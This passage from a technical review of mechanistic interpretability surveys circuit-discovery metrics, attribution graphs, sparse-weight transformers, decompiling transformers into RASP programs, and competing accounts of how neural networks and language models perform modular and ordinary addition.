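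This is still true, and the two metrics now give sharply different results. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports first place on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6. A circuit that matched its model perfectly would score 1, so on average these circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the models do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show this overshoot on GPT-2, and their method beats the published Matryoshka circuits on CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the right answer, because small circuits containing them score low. CMD still seems the better guide for extracting an algorithm, since the aim is to recover what the model does, including any suppression of the right answer.

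Neither metric shows whether a circuit is the right one, because nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) uses models whose circuits are known by construction. Someone writes a small program, a compiler turns it into transformer weights, and further training makes the weights look more natural while preserving the circuit. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network on 25 such cases to predict which edges belong to the circuit, and tested it on 16 others. The median chance that a true edge outranked a false one was 0.946, and it fell to 0.926 when they stopped the network from passing information between edges. A simpler method, fitted separately to each case, reached 0.950. A trained circuit finder can therefore carry over to new cases, but training one requires known circuits, and it may not work on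 models that learned their methods from text.

All of these tests check only where a circuit is. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that humans still do most of the work of figuring out what the circuit does.

### A graph for a single prompt

A task circuit covers many prompts, while an attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, which features influenced the output and which influenced other features. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, builds these graphs from the features of a cross-layer transcoder.

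The method first runs the model on the prompt and records the active features, the attention weights, and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors. It then freezes the attention weights and the rescaling at their recorded values. With these fixed, everything that happens between one feature's output and another's input is multiplication by constants and addition. The input to feature *t* is therefore a plain sum over earlier sources *s*:

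input(t) = Σ_s a_s (r_t · J d_s) + constant

Here r_t and d_s are the reading and writing directions that define a virtual weight, a_s is the strength of the source, and J is the frozen route between the two features, including any attention heads on the way. Each term of the sum is an edge. If a source has strength 2 and r_t · J d_s is 0.6, the source contributes 1.2 to the target. The prompt's tokens and the transcoder's errors also count as sources, and the output logits are the final targets. The full graph is too big to read, so the last step prunes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

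The resulting graph describes the model's computation on one prompt. For a prompt that ends inside a double-quoted string, it might show a feature for the opening mark raising the logit of the closing one. But because the attention weights are frozen, the graph doesn't explain why the head attended to the opening mark. It also omits features that were inactive on this prompt but would matter on another. An algorithm has to specify what happens when the input changes, so extracting one would require either many graphs that fit one rule or weights that hold on every prompt. Virtual weights hold on every prompt, but interference makes them too noisy to give clean circuits. Later work by Kamath and colleagues traces how features direct attention, but the explanations are usually spread over many heads.

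### Training a model to have few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided much of this difficulty by training new models whose circuits would be easy to isolate. The models are small GPT-2-style transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, the team set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer entries over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which the team calls channels, so it is harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

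The team wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. The nodes are much smaller than whole heads or MLPs. Each is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a component reads or writes a residual channel. Each edge is a single nonzero weight. To find the circuit, they learned a yes-or-no mask for every node, minimising the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. They fixed each deleted node at its average activation over the training data.

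At equal training loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to interpret.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model's vocabulary has single tokens for an opening bracket with a double quotation mark, `("`, and with a single one, `('`. The circuit works as follows:

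1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to both tokens and writes a positive number to channel 985. It detects an opening quotation mark of either type.
2. A second neuron in the same MLP writes to channel 460, with a positive number for `("` and a negative one for `('`. It records the type.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses channel 985 for its keys. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the match is strongest at the opening mark and the head attends there.
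4. The same head uses channel 460 for its values. It therefore copies the sign of the type to the last token, where a positive number favours the double closing mark and a negative one the single mark.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. To check that the query is constant, the team fixed it at one value across the whole training distribution. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

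This is close to the look-back program for quotation marks, except that nothing in these nine edges favours the latest mark. If a file has an earlier string that uses the other type of quotation mark, the head has two matching keys and two values of opposite sign, which would tend to cancel. The team claims the mechanism only for its own task prompts, and closing strings in ordinary code presumably requires more of the network.

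The bracket circuit determines whether a list should close with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head applies a threshold to the result. If the model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a low loss on the pruned circuit, but Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand to get a clean description, and chose the three circuits they studied closely because they seemed simple. They also concede that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and critics have since argued that the circuits are unfaithful.

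A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are too scattered for that. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to train a frontier model this way, but they hope for a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3.

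To learn about existing models, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the bridges so that a computation could start in one model and finish in the other. In a four-layer pair, they found the sparse model's channel for quotation type, changed its value from double to single, and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of producing a closing single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. These edits show that the bridge can locate a property the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes with the same circuit. The team suggests training bridged models on narrow kinds of text that matter for safety, such as deception or refusal, where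 a full account of the dense model would be impractical.

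## Turning a circuit into a short program

A program replaces a circuit's heads, neurons and weights with operations on named variables. Unlike the circuit, it can run without the model, and the same few lines cover inputs of every length.

When a model copies a list, a circuit drawn over token positions must grow with the list. Suppose the model reads 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, and must then write the same numbers in the same order. Once it has written 14, the next number is whichever one followed 14 in the input. That number could be at any position, so the circuit needs an edge from every position to the output. A program needs only one rule, which is to find the position whose preceding token equals the current token and copy the token there. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recovered programs like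 this from small transformers trained by standard methods.

### A language that mirrors the transformer

RASP (Weiss et al., 2021) is a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Any RASP program can run as a transformer, and the compiler Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) produces the weights. Decompiling weights into a program is harder because a trained network has no obvious division into RASP operations.

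Huang and colleagues use a dialect called D-RASP, for "decompiled RASP". In the original language, a selector marks each pair of positions as matching or not. In D-RASP it gives the pair a score, as real attention does. Every program starts with two variables. At each position, `token` is a list with a 1 for the token found there and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and `pos` records the position in the same way. Four operations build on these:

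- `select` scores how strongly position i should attend to position s. The score is q(i)ᵀ A k(s), where q and k are existing variables and A is a matrix stored in the program. A simpler form leaves out q and scores each position by k alone.
- `aggregate` adds up any number of selectors, turns the totals into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of a variable over all positions up to i. With no selectors, every position counts equally.
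- `element_wise_op` applies a function to each position separately, as an MLP does.
- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to get one logit per vocabulary token. The program adds up the logits from all its `project` lines.

For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the extracted program has three lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
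```

The conference slides by Huang and colleagues use the string "o b r o" between a start marker and a separator. At the separator, the program's first line averages over all six positions, so `a1` contains 2/6 for "o" and 1/6 for each of the other four symbols. The matrix `inp==out` has ones on its diagonal and passes each symbol's share to that symbol's logit, so "o" gets the highest logit.

### Rewriting the model exactly

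One part of a transformer doesn't fit into these operations. Before a component reads the residual stream, layer normalisation rescales the vector x:

LayerNorm(x) = γ (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε) + β

Layer norm is nonlinear because it divides by √(var(x) + ε), which depends on x. The linear layer-norm assumption is that replacing γ/√(var(x) + ε) with a constant γ′ barely changes the model's output. Baroni and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning can convert trained language models to this form with little loss of performance.

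Huang and colleagues prove that if a GPT-2-style transformer satisfies the assumption exactly, some D-RASP program computes the same outputs on every input, and one can write it down directly from the weights. The proof works by multiplying out the attention scores. In the first layer, the vector at each position is E·token + P·pos, where E and P are the model's embedding matrices. If Q and K are a head's query and key matrices, its score for a pair of positions i and s is

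(E token(i) + P pos(i))ᵀ QᵀK (E token(s) + P pos(s))

The attention score expands into four terms, one for each pairing of `token` or `pos` at position i with `token` or `pos` at position s. Each term becomes a `select` line. For example, the line that pairs tokens with positions has the matrix EᵀQᵀKP, with one row per vocabulary token and one column per position. Neither axis uses the model's internal dimensions, so a person can look up which token attends to which position. The head then averages `token` and `pos` separately, creating two new variables that the next layer treats in the same way.

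The resulting program is exact but enormous. If n variables exist before a layer with H heads, each head makes an averaged copy of every one, and the MLP adds one more:

n + nH + 1 = n(1 + H) + 1

With four heads, 2 variables become 11 after one layer, 56 after two and 281 after three. The number of selectors grows even faster because each head needs one for every pair of variables, which is 78,961 per head for 281 variables.

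The published line counts are even higher because they are calculated as if each MLP were split into a separate function for every variable it reads. With this split, each four-head layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. For the most-frequent-symbol task, a one-layer model has 56 lines (unrelated to the 56 variables above) and a four-layer model has 16,201,616, about 16 million of which are selectors in the last layer. Simplification reduced both programs to three lines.

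### Making the program short

Simplification begins with causal pruning, which removes inputs to an operation when the model's predictions hardly depend on them. Huang and colleagues adapt the learned masks used in circuit discovery and replace whatever they remove with a learned constant. The constant is the same at every position, so it doesn't tie the program to one input length. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune whole connections between components, then expand the remaining ones into separate paths, and finally prune individual selectors. In the same training, they also learn the constants that make layer normalisation linear.

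The second step splits MLPs. A function of several variables is hard to read, so the pipeline tries to replace it with a sum of functions that take one variable each:

f(v₁, …, v_s) ≈ f₁(v₁) + … + f_s(v_s)

The pipeline refits the small functions to preserve the model's output, and pruning can then remove them one by one. In the published programs, 88% of MLP operations ended up with a single input. Splitting fails when the output depends on a combination of inputs that a sum of small functions can't reproduce, and the pipeline then keeps the joint function.

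The last step compares the remaining functions and matrices with a library of primitives, which are simple operations with known meanings. One function primitive leaves its input unchanged, and another puts a 1 at the largest entry and 0 elsewhere. Matrix primitives for `select` include "attend to the same token" (`k==q`) and "attend to the position just before" (`k==q-1`). To test a function primitive, the pipeline applies it to sample inputs, finds the linear map that best fits the results to the MLP's real outputs, and runs the altered model. The linear map is folded into later matrices.

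Success at each stage is measured by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the original model make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. A program succeeds at 90% or more. A function primitive also needs 90%, while a matrix primitive may lower the match to 95% of its value after pruning. Taken literally, the rule for matrix primitives would let a program with a 90% match after pruning fall to 85.5%. However, the average match rose from 93% after the first round of pruning to 95% at the end.

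Primitives from the library replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations. For the rest, the pipeline either pushes matrix entries towards zero and whole numbers or displays what a function does to sample inputs. These steps are automatic, but a person then has to work out what the results mean, so much of the final explanation is still human interpretation.

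### The programs that came out

The models had one to four layers, up to four heads per layer, and residual streams of 16 to 256 entries. Each learned one task from inputs of up to about 50 tokens, and Huang and colleagues tested it on inputs of up to 150. They were checking a conjecture from earlier theoretical work that a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones if a short RASP program exists for the task.

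Of 11 algorithmic tasks, eight had at least one model that generalised to longer inputs, and each of these gave a program. The other three were copying strings with repeated symbols, computing parity (whether a string contains an even number of ones) and binary addition, and none of them yielded one. Most of the successful programs are short enough to describe in a sentence:

| Task | Example | What the program does |
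|---|---|---|
| Copy a list without repeats | 14 23 6 9 → 14 23 6 9 | Finds the position whose preceding token equals the current one and outputs the token there |
| Sort | 10 15 4 9 → 4 9 10 15 | Attends most to the smallest number above the current one, then keeps only the largest share |
| Count | 12 16 → 12 13 14 15 16 | Maps each number to the next with a fixed matrix; attention handles starting and stopping |

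The sorting program needs no extra rule for stopping. After 15, no larger number is left to attend to, so attention spreads over the whole list, and the element-wise function maps the resulting average to the end marker.

The team also trained models on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. At each position, the model had to say which symbols could come next. In one language, "a" opens a bracket, "b" closes it, and brackets may nest at most four deep. This is the extracted program:

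```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The sigmoid in the last line judges each symbol separately, so several can be allowed at once. For the string "a a a a b b b b", the program works like this:

| String so far | Shares of start marker, a, b | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| (start marker only) | 1, 0, 0 | a, end |
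| a a a a | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | b |
| a a a a b | 1/6, 4/6, 1/6 | a, b |
| a a a a b b b b | 1/9, 4/9, 4/9 | a, end |

The rule needs a count because nesting must stop at four, but the average in line 1 gives only shares. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share of n positions is 1/n, which can serve as the unit for counting. Line 2 allows "a" when the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is less than four times the share of the start marker. It allows "b" when the share of "a" is larger, and the end when the two shares are equal.

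No primitive matched line 2, so its function is still a fitted network, and the rule comes from inspecting how that network responds to sample inputs. A single bracket changes the shares by only about 1/n, so the threshold gets harder to hit as strings grow. This may be why the model's accuracy fell from 100% on strings of up to 100 tokens to 98.3% on longer ones.

Different networks often contained the same program. For each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seed. The ten models trained to find the most frequent symbol had seven different circuits after pruning, but all ten reduced to the same program, because the program doesn't depend on which head does the averaging. Models trained on the same task could also have different programs. For copying strings in which each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs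 only once, one model's program stored three symbols together in one variable, while another's used only selecting and averaging.

### When no program comes out

The formal languages are a harder test of the conjecture. Fourteen of the 17 models generalised to longer strings, but decompilation produced programs for only nine of those. The other five had perfect accuracy at every length tested, but the method failed on them because it could not make their layer normalisation linear. A model may still have a simple algorithm when decompilation fails. For example, one of the five was the model for brackets nested up to three deep. The models for depths 2, 4 and 12 all yielded counting programs, so the depth-3 model may well count too, in a way that relies on the rescaling in layer normalisation.

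Theory does predict the failure for one of the five languages. This language consists of the strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0, and a RASP dialect closely related to D-RASP cannot express it. Huang and colleagues suspect their test strings were too easy to expose the model's mistakes.

In the main comparison, the pipeline extracted no program from any model that failed on longer inputs. The authors interpret this as a finding about transformers, that such models use tangled heuristics with no short program behind them. The evidence only partly supports this interpretation. The pipeline requires a program to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including those where the model fails and its errors may follow no pattern. The team therefore took six models that were nearly perfect on the training lengths and poor beyond them, and repeated the first stage of pruning on the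 training lengths alone. Three now passed. The other three still failed, with a match near zero once layer normalisation was made linear, so some property of these models makes the method fail even where they give the right answers.

Generalising to longer inputs makes decompilation much more likely, but the ten-seed experiment also has exceptions. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, two of the ten models gave programs although none reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs. On copying with unique pairs, all ten generalised but only seven gave programs.

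### How short is too short

As with circuits, a shorter program usually matches the model less well. Huang and colleagues ran the pruning at many penalty settings, plotted match against length, and chose the shortest program with a match of at least 90%. This threshold is a convention they say they chose by common sense. It allows the program to disagree with the model on one input in ten, which is too many for a proof about the model.

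The average can also hide a wrong rule. In the bracket language, for example, stronger pruning might have produced a program that always allows "a", allows "b" when there have been more "a"s than "b"s, and allows the end when the counts are equal. That program describes brackets of unlimited depth. It agrees with the model on every string that never reaches depth four, so it passes if fewer than 10% of the test strings go that deep, even though it is wrong every time a string reaches that limit. Errors that all fall on one kind of input suggest that simplification has removed a condition the model uses. The remedy is to test inputs near the suspected boundary and check whether a slightly longer program gets them right.

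Another check is to compare programs from different penalty settings. For ten of the 21 decompiled models, all the runs above 90% gave the same program. For 17 of them, every such run either added to the chosen circuit or removed something from it. A shorter program from these runs is usually a coarser version of the longer one and rarely a different algorithm.

### Networks designed to be readable

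A transformer can also be constrained so that it converts to code without any pruning. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) does this by giving every component its own, non-overlapping slots in the residual stream. Each head reads three named variables, as query, key and value. A learned table pairs each query value with one key value, and the head attends to the nearest position with that key value. MLPs become lookup tables.

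Gradient descent cannot train yes-or-no choices directly, so training adjusts probabilities over the choices instead. Lowering a temperature setting during training pushes these probabilities close to 0 or 1. Fixed rules then translate the most likely choices into a Python program that computes exactly what the final network computes.

Friedman and colleagues trained such models on sorting, bracket languages and other algorithmic tasks, as well as text classification and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in text). They report results on par with standard transformers of similar size, but say that discrete training brings difficulties. The code is exact but not always concise. In one example, a head that mostly reads the previous token becomes a list of cases: position 2 reads position 1, position 3 reads position 2, and so on, except that position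 9 reads position 0. A person can see the general rule, but the program covers only the listed positions.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aim for formulas instead of tables. Their Discrete Transformer keeps single numbers in its residual stream. Attention heads only fetch a number from elsewhere, and small MLPs with two inputs do the arithmetic. After training, the method checks whether each head always looks back a fixed distance or always picks the largest or smallest number in a window. For each MLP, it uses symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits recorded inputs and outputs.

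One model learned whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. Its raw code has awkward constants such as 3.57 and −0.56, but multiplying out and rounding gives

y_t = x_t + x_{t−1} − 2 x_t x_{t−1}

which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. Two others scored 0.98 and 0.99, while dividing a binary number by three scored 0.67 and simulating motion in a magnetic field scored 0.02. The programs also had low errors on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a falling object. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, however, and they note that combining information from many positions may take more layers as inputs get longer.

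The architecture also influences which algorithm a model learns. Removing the MLPs from a model that returns the larger of two numbers made it switch from arithmetic to an attention head that picks the maximum. An algorithm from a constrained network is therefore weak evidence about what an ordinary transformer would learn on the same task.

### State machines and learned decompilers

MIPS, the method in *Opening the AI black box*, starts from a recurrent network, an older design that reads one item at a time and carries a hidden state forward. If the items are discrete, the hidden states tend to form tight clusters, and the network then behaves as a finite-state machine, in which the current state and the next item determine the new state. MIPS looks for the smallest network that solves the task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and tries to interpret the clusters as bits or whole numbers.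 For example, states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are separated by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. Symbolic regression then finds formulas for the transitions between states.

For adding two binary numbers, MIPS rediscovered the method taught in school. In its code, `c` and `d` are the next two digits, and `b` is the carry:

```python
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

The first line gives the digit of the sum, and the second gives the new carry. MIPS solved 32 of 62 benchmark tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote code from the same kind of examples, solved 30. The benchmark included only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures all occurred during extraction. In some, noise blurred the clusters and put wrong entries in the transition table. In others, such as finding the most frequent number, the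 network stored a continuous quantity, so there were no clusters to find.

A learned decompiler is a network trained to reverse Tracr's compilation. Researchers generate many RASP programs, compile each into weights with Tracr, and train the decompiler to recover the program from the weights. Huang and colleagues cite three such projects from 2023 and 2024, all of which work on models that Tracr built. Like Tan and colleagues' circuit finder, these decompilers need training examples with known answers. Compiled models provide those answers, but their weights follow a regular plan that ordinary training doesn't impose.

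| Method | What it assumes | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Decompilation to D-RASP | A GPT-2-style transformer whose layer normalisation can be made linear | Single-task models with up to four layers |
| Transformer Programs | Freedom to train a constrained transformer on discrete variables | Algorithmic tasks, text classification, named-entity recognition |
| Discrete Transformer | Freedom to train a constrained transformer; rules that short formulas can express | Small numerical tasks |
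| MIPS | A recurrent network whose states represent bits or whole numbers | 32 of 62 tasks on short lists |
| Learned decompilers | Weights that resemble a compiler's output | Models compiled by Tracr |

Decompilation to D-RASP is the most relevant of these methods to language models, because it is the only one that takes an ordinarily trained transformer as it is. It is still far from handling a modern language model. It relies on GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most newer models have dropped, and its readable matrices have a row for every vocabulary token, which is manageable with 150 tokens but much less so with 50,000. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, because its training text is so varied, but they suggest that one might contain short programs for particular tasks. Their best evidence is the copying program,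 which notes the previous token and then searches for a match, the same two steps performed by the induction heads that researchers have found in many real language models.

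## Clean algorithms and collections of heuristics inside models

Extracting a short program from a model only works if a short program can describe how the model computes its answers. The model might instead combine hundreds of partial rules, each favouring the right answer on some inputs. Arithmetic is a good test because the right answer is always known. Small networks trained on a single arithmetic task can contain very clean algorithms. Two teams studied some of the same language models, which had learned to add from ordinary text, and disagreed about whether those models use an algorithm at all.

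### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113, where 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

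The network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of that angle, then adds the two angles with the identities taught in school:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Take 70 + 60 at frequency 14, where each number is 14/113 of a turn beyond the one before. The number 70 is 980/113 of a turn from zero. Without the whole turns, this is 76/113, or 242.1°. In the same way, 60 ends up at 49/113, or 156.1°. The identities give

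cos = (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.79

sin = (−0.884)(−0.914) + (−0.468)(0.405) = 0.62

This is the point at 38.2°, or 12/113 of a turn, which represents 17. The network scores each candidate answer c with cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the rest.

At this frequency, however, 9 and 25 are only 1/113 of a turn away from 17, so they score 0.998. Exact arithmetic would still pick 17, but a network would need enormous weights to turn such a small margin into a confident prediction. The trained network uses five frequencies and adds up their scores. If all five count equally, the scores are as follows:

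| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The number 33 is one of the two closest rivals (the other is 1), so the margin has grown from 0.002 to 2.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made performance much worse. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, which means the parts of the network that the algorithm leaves out were making the network's predictions slightly worse.

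The network first memorised the training pairs, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The circular mechanism had been forming alongside the memorised answers since about pass 1,400. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, then removed the memorised part. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks never showed this jump in accuracy. A network can therefore contain a clean algorithm and memorised cases at the same time, and the training conditions affect which one remains.

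### The clock and the pizza

Other networks seem to solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They call the procedure described above the "clock". It has to multiply a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*, which attention can do. When they fixed the attention weights at a constant value, the network still learned the task, but by a procedure they call the "pizza".

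The pizza starts from the same circle and takes the midpoint between the two numbers:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to tell which slice of the disc the midpoint is in. This takes absolute values instead of products, and an MLP can compute those easily. The two procedures give candidate c different scores:

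clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the pizza network scored 91.4% and the clock network scored 100%.

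They then mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions, and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention rose. But most of their networks had no clear circles. By their strict measure, 34% of the one-layer transformers used circular representations, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the team left for later study.

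Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders for several suitable divisors. In the example above, frequency 14 leaves 17 and a few other candidates, such as 9 and 25, and frequency 35 rules those two out. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues treated all the neurons for one frequency as a group and compared hundreds of circuits. They conclude that networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention implement the same algorithm through geometrically equivalent representations.

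Whether the two networks count as using one algorithm or two depends on what the description is for. The shared description explains why both networks get the right answer, but predicting which inputs will fail when part of the network is damaged still requires the extra factor in the pizza formula.

A bad choice of coordinates can also hide a clean algorithm. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they use discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so adding the exponents gives 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. If the numbers are arranged by exponent instead of by size, a few frequencies are enough and the clock algorithm becomes visible.

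### A bag of heuristics

Training does not push language models toward one tidy method for addition, since sums make up only a small part of the training text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J handle prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The prompts covered all four basic operations and used numbers that the models read as single tokens.

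They replaced activations with values from other prompts to find the components that mattered. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. This circuit recovered 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance by their measure. Within those MLPs, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) were enough.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even or falls within a certain range. No single neuron identifies 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but each raises its logit slightly. If a second neuron raises the logits of numbers ending in 8, for example, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both.

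Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such heuristic. They switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. On prompts where the heuristic applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a bigger drop than on other prompts. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to a prompt reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", which falls between a robust algorithm and memorised answers. In Pythia, this was already the main mechanism at the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, so it didn't replace a cleaner method learned earlier.

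People defined the categories by looking at activation patterns, which Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge could impose human ideas on the model. A neuron also counted as an example of a heuristic if as little as 60% of its behaviour overlapped with the expected pattern.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that all three use a form of the clock algorithm.

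"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" models the vector for a number *a* as a combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The paper calls this a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a helix. The period-10 circle gives the last digit, and the period-2 circle shows whether the number is even.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it an addition problem, replaced the vector for the first number with the helix's approximation of a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for that number's actual vector, 6.13 for an approximation from the nine main directions in which the vectors vary, and 3.09 for a polynomial approximation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had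 no effect, so the helix's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

Their account of GPT-J has four steps:

1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the last position.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

The evidence is weakest for step 3, where Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities but could not isolate that computation. The helix for a + b also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they take this as a sign that Llama uses additional methods. Even in GPT-J, the helix did worse than the nine-direction approximation on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

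They also tested why a model would use circles when it could add positions along a line. A line fitted GPT-J's number vectors very well (R² = 0.997), but adding numbers by their positions on it was right less than 20% of the time for answers below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Circles tolerate noise better because small errors in position rarely change the last digit.

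### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, and found two parallel paths for 36 + 59. One path works with rough values, such as "about 40 plus about 60", and gets about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. A review of the paper by ht0324 compares the last-digit features to memorised multiplication tables, since one of them responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes outputs ending in 5.

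One graph doesn't show how the model handles every sum. A full table of last digits would need only 55 entries, one for each unordered pair of digits, so this path could still be part of a fairly short program.

### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from describing the same thing at different levels. The helix describes how a model stores numbers, while the heuristics describe what single neurons do with them. A neuron whose activation repeats every 10 as a + b increases responds most to answers with certain last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the period-10 circle, and Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic about the result's last digit. The two paths in Haiku fit both descriptions.

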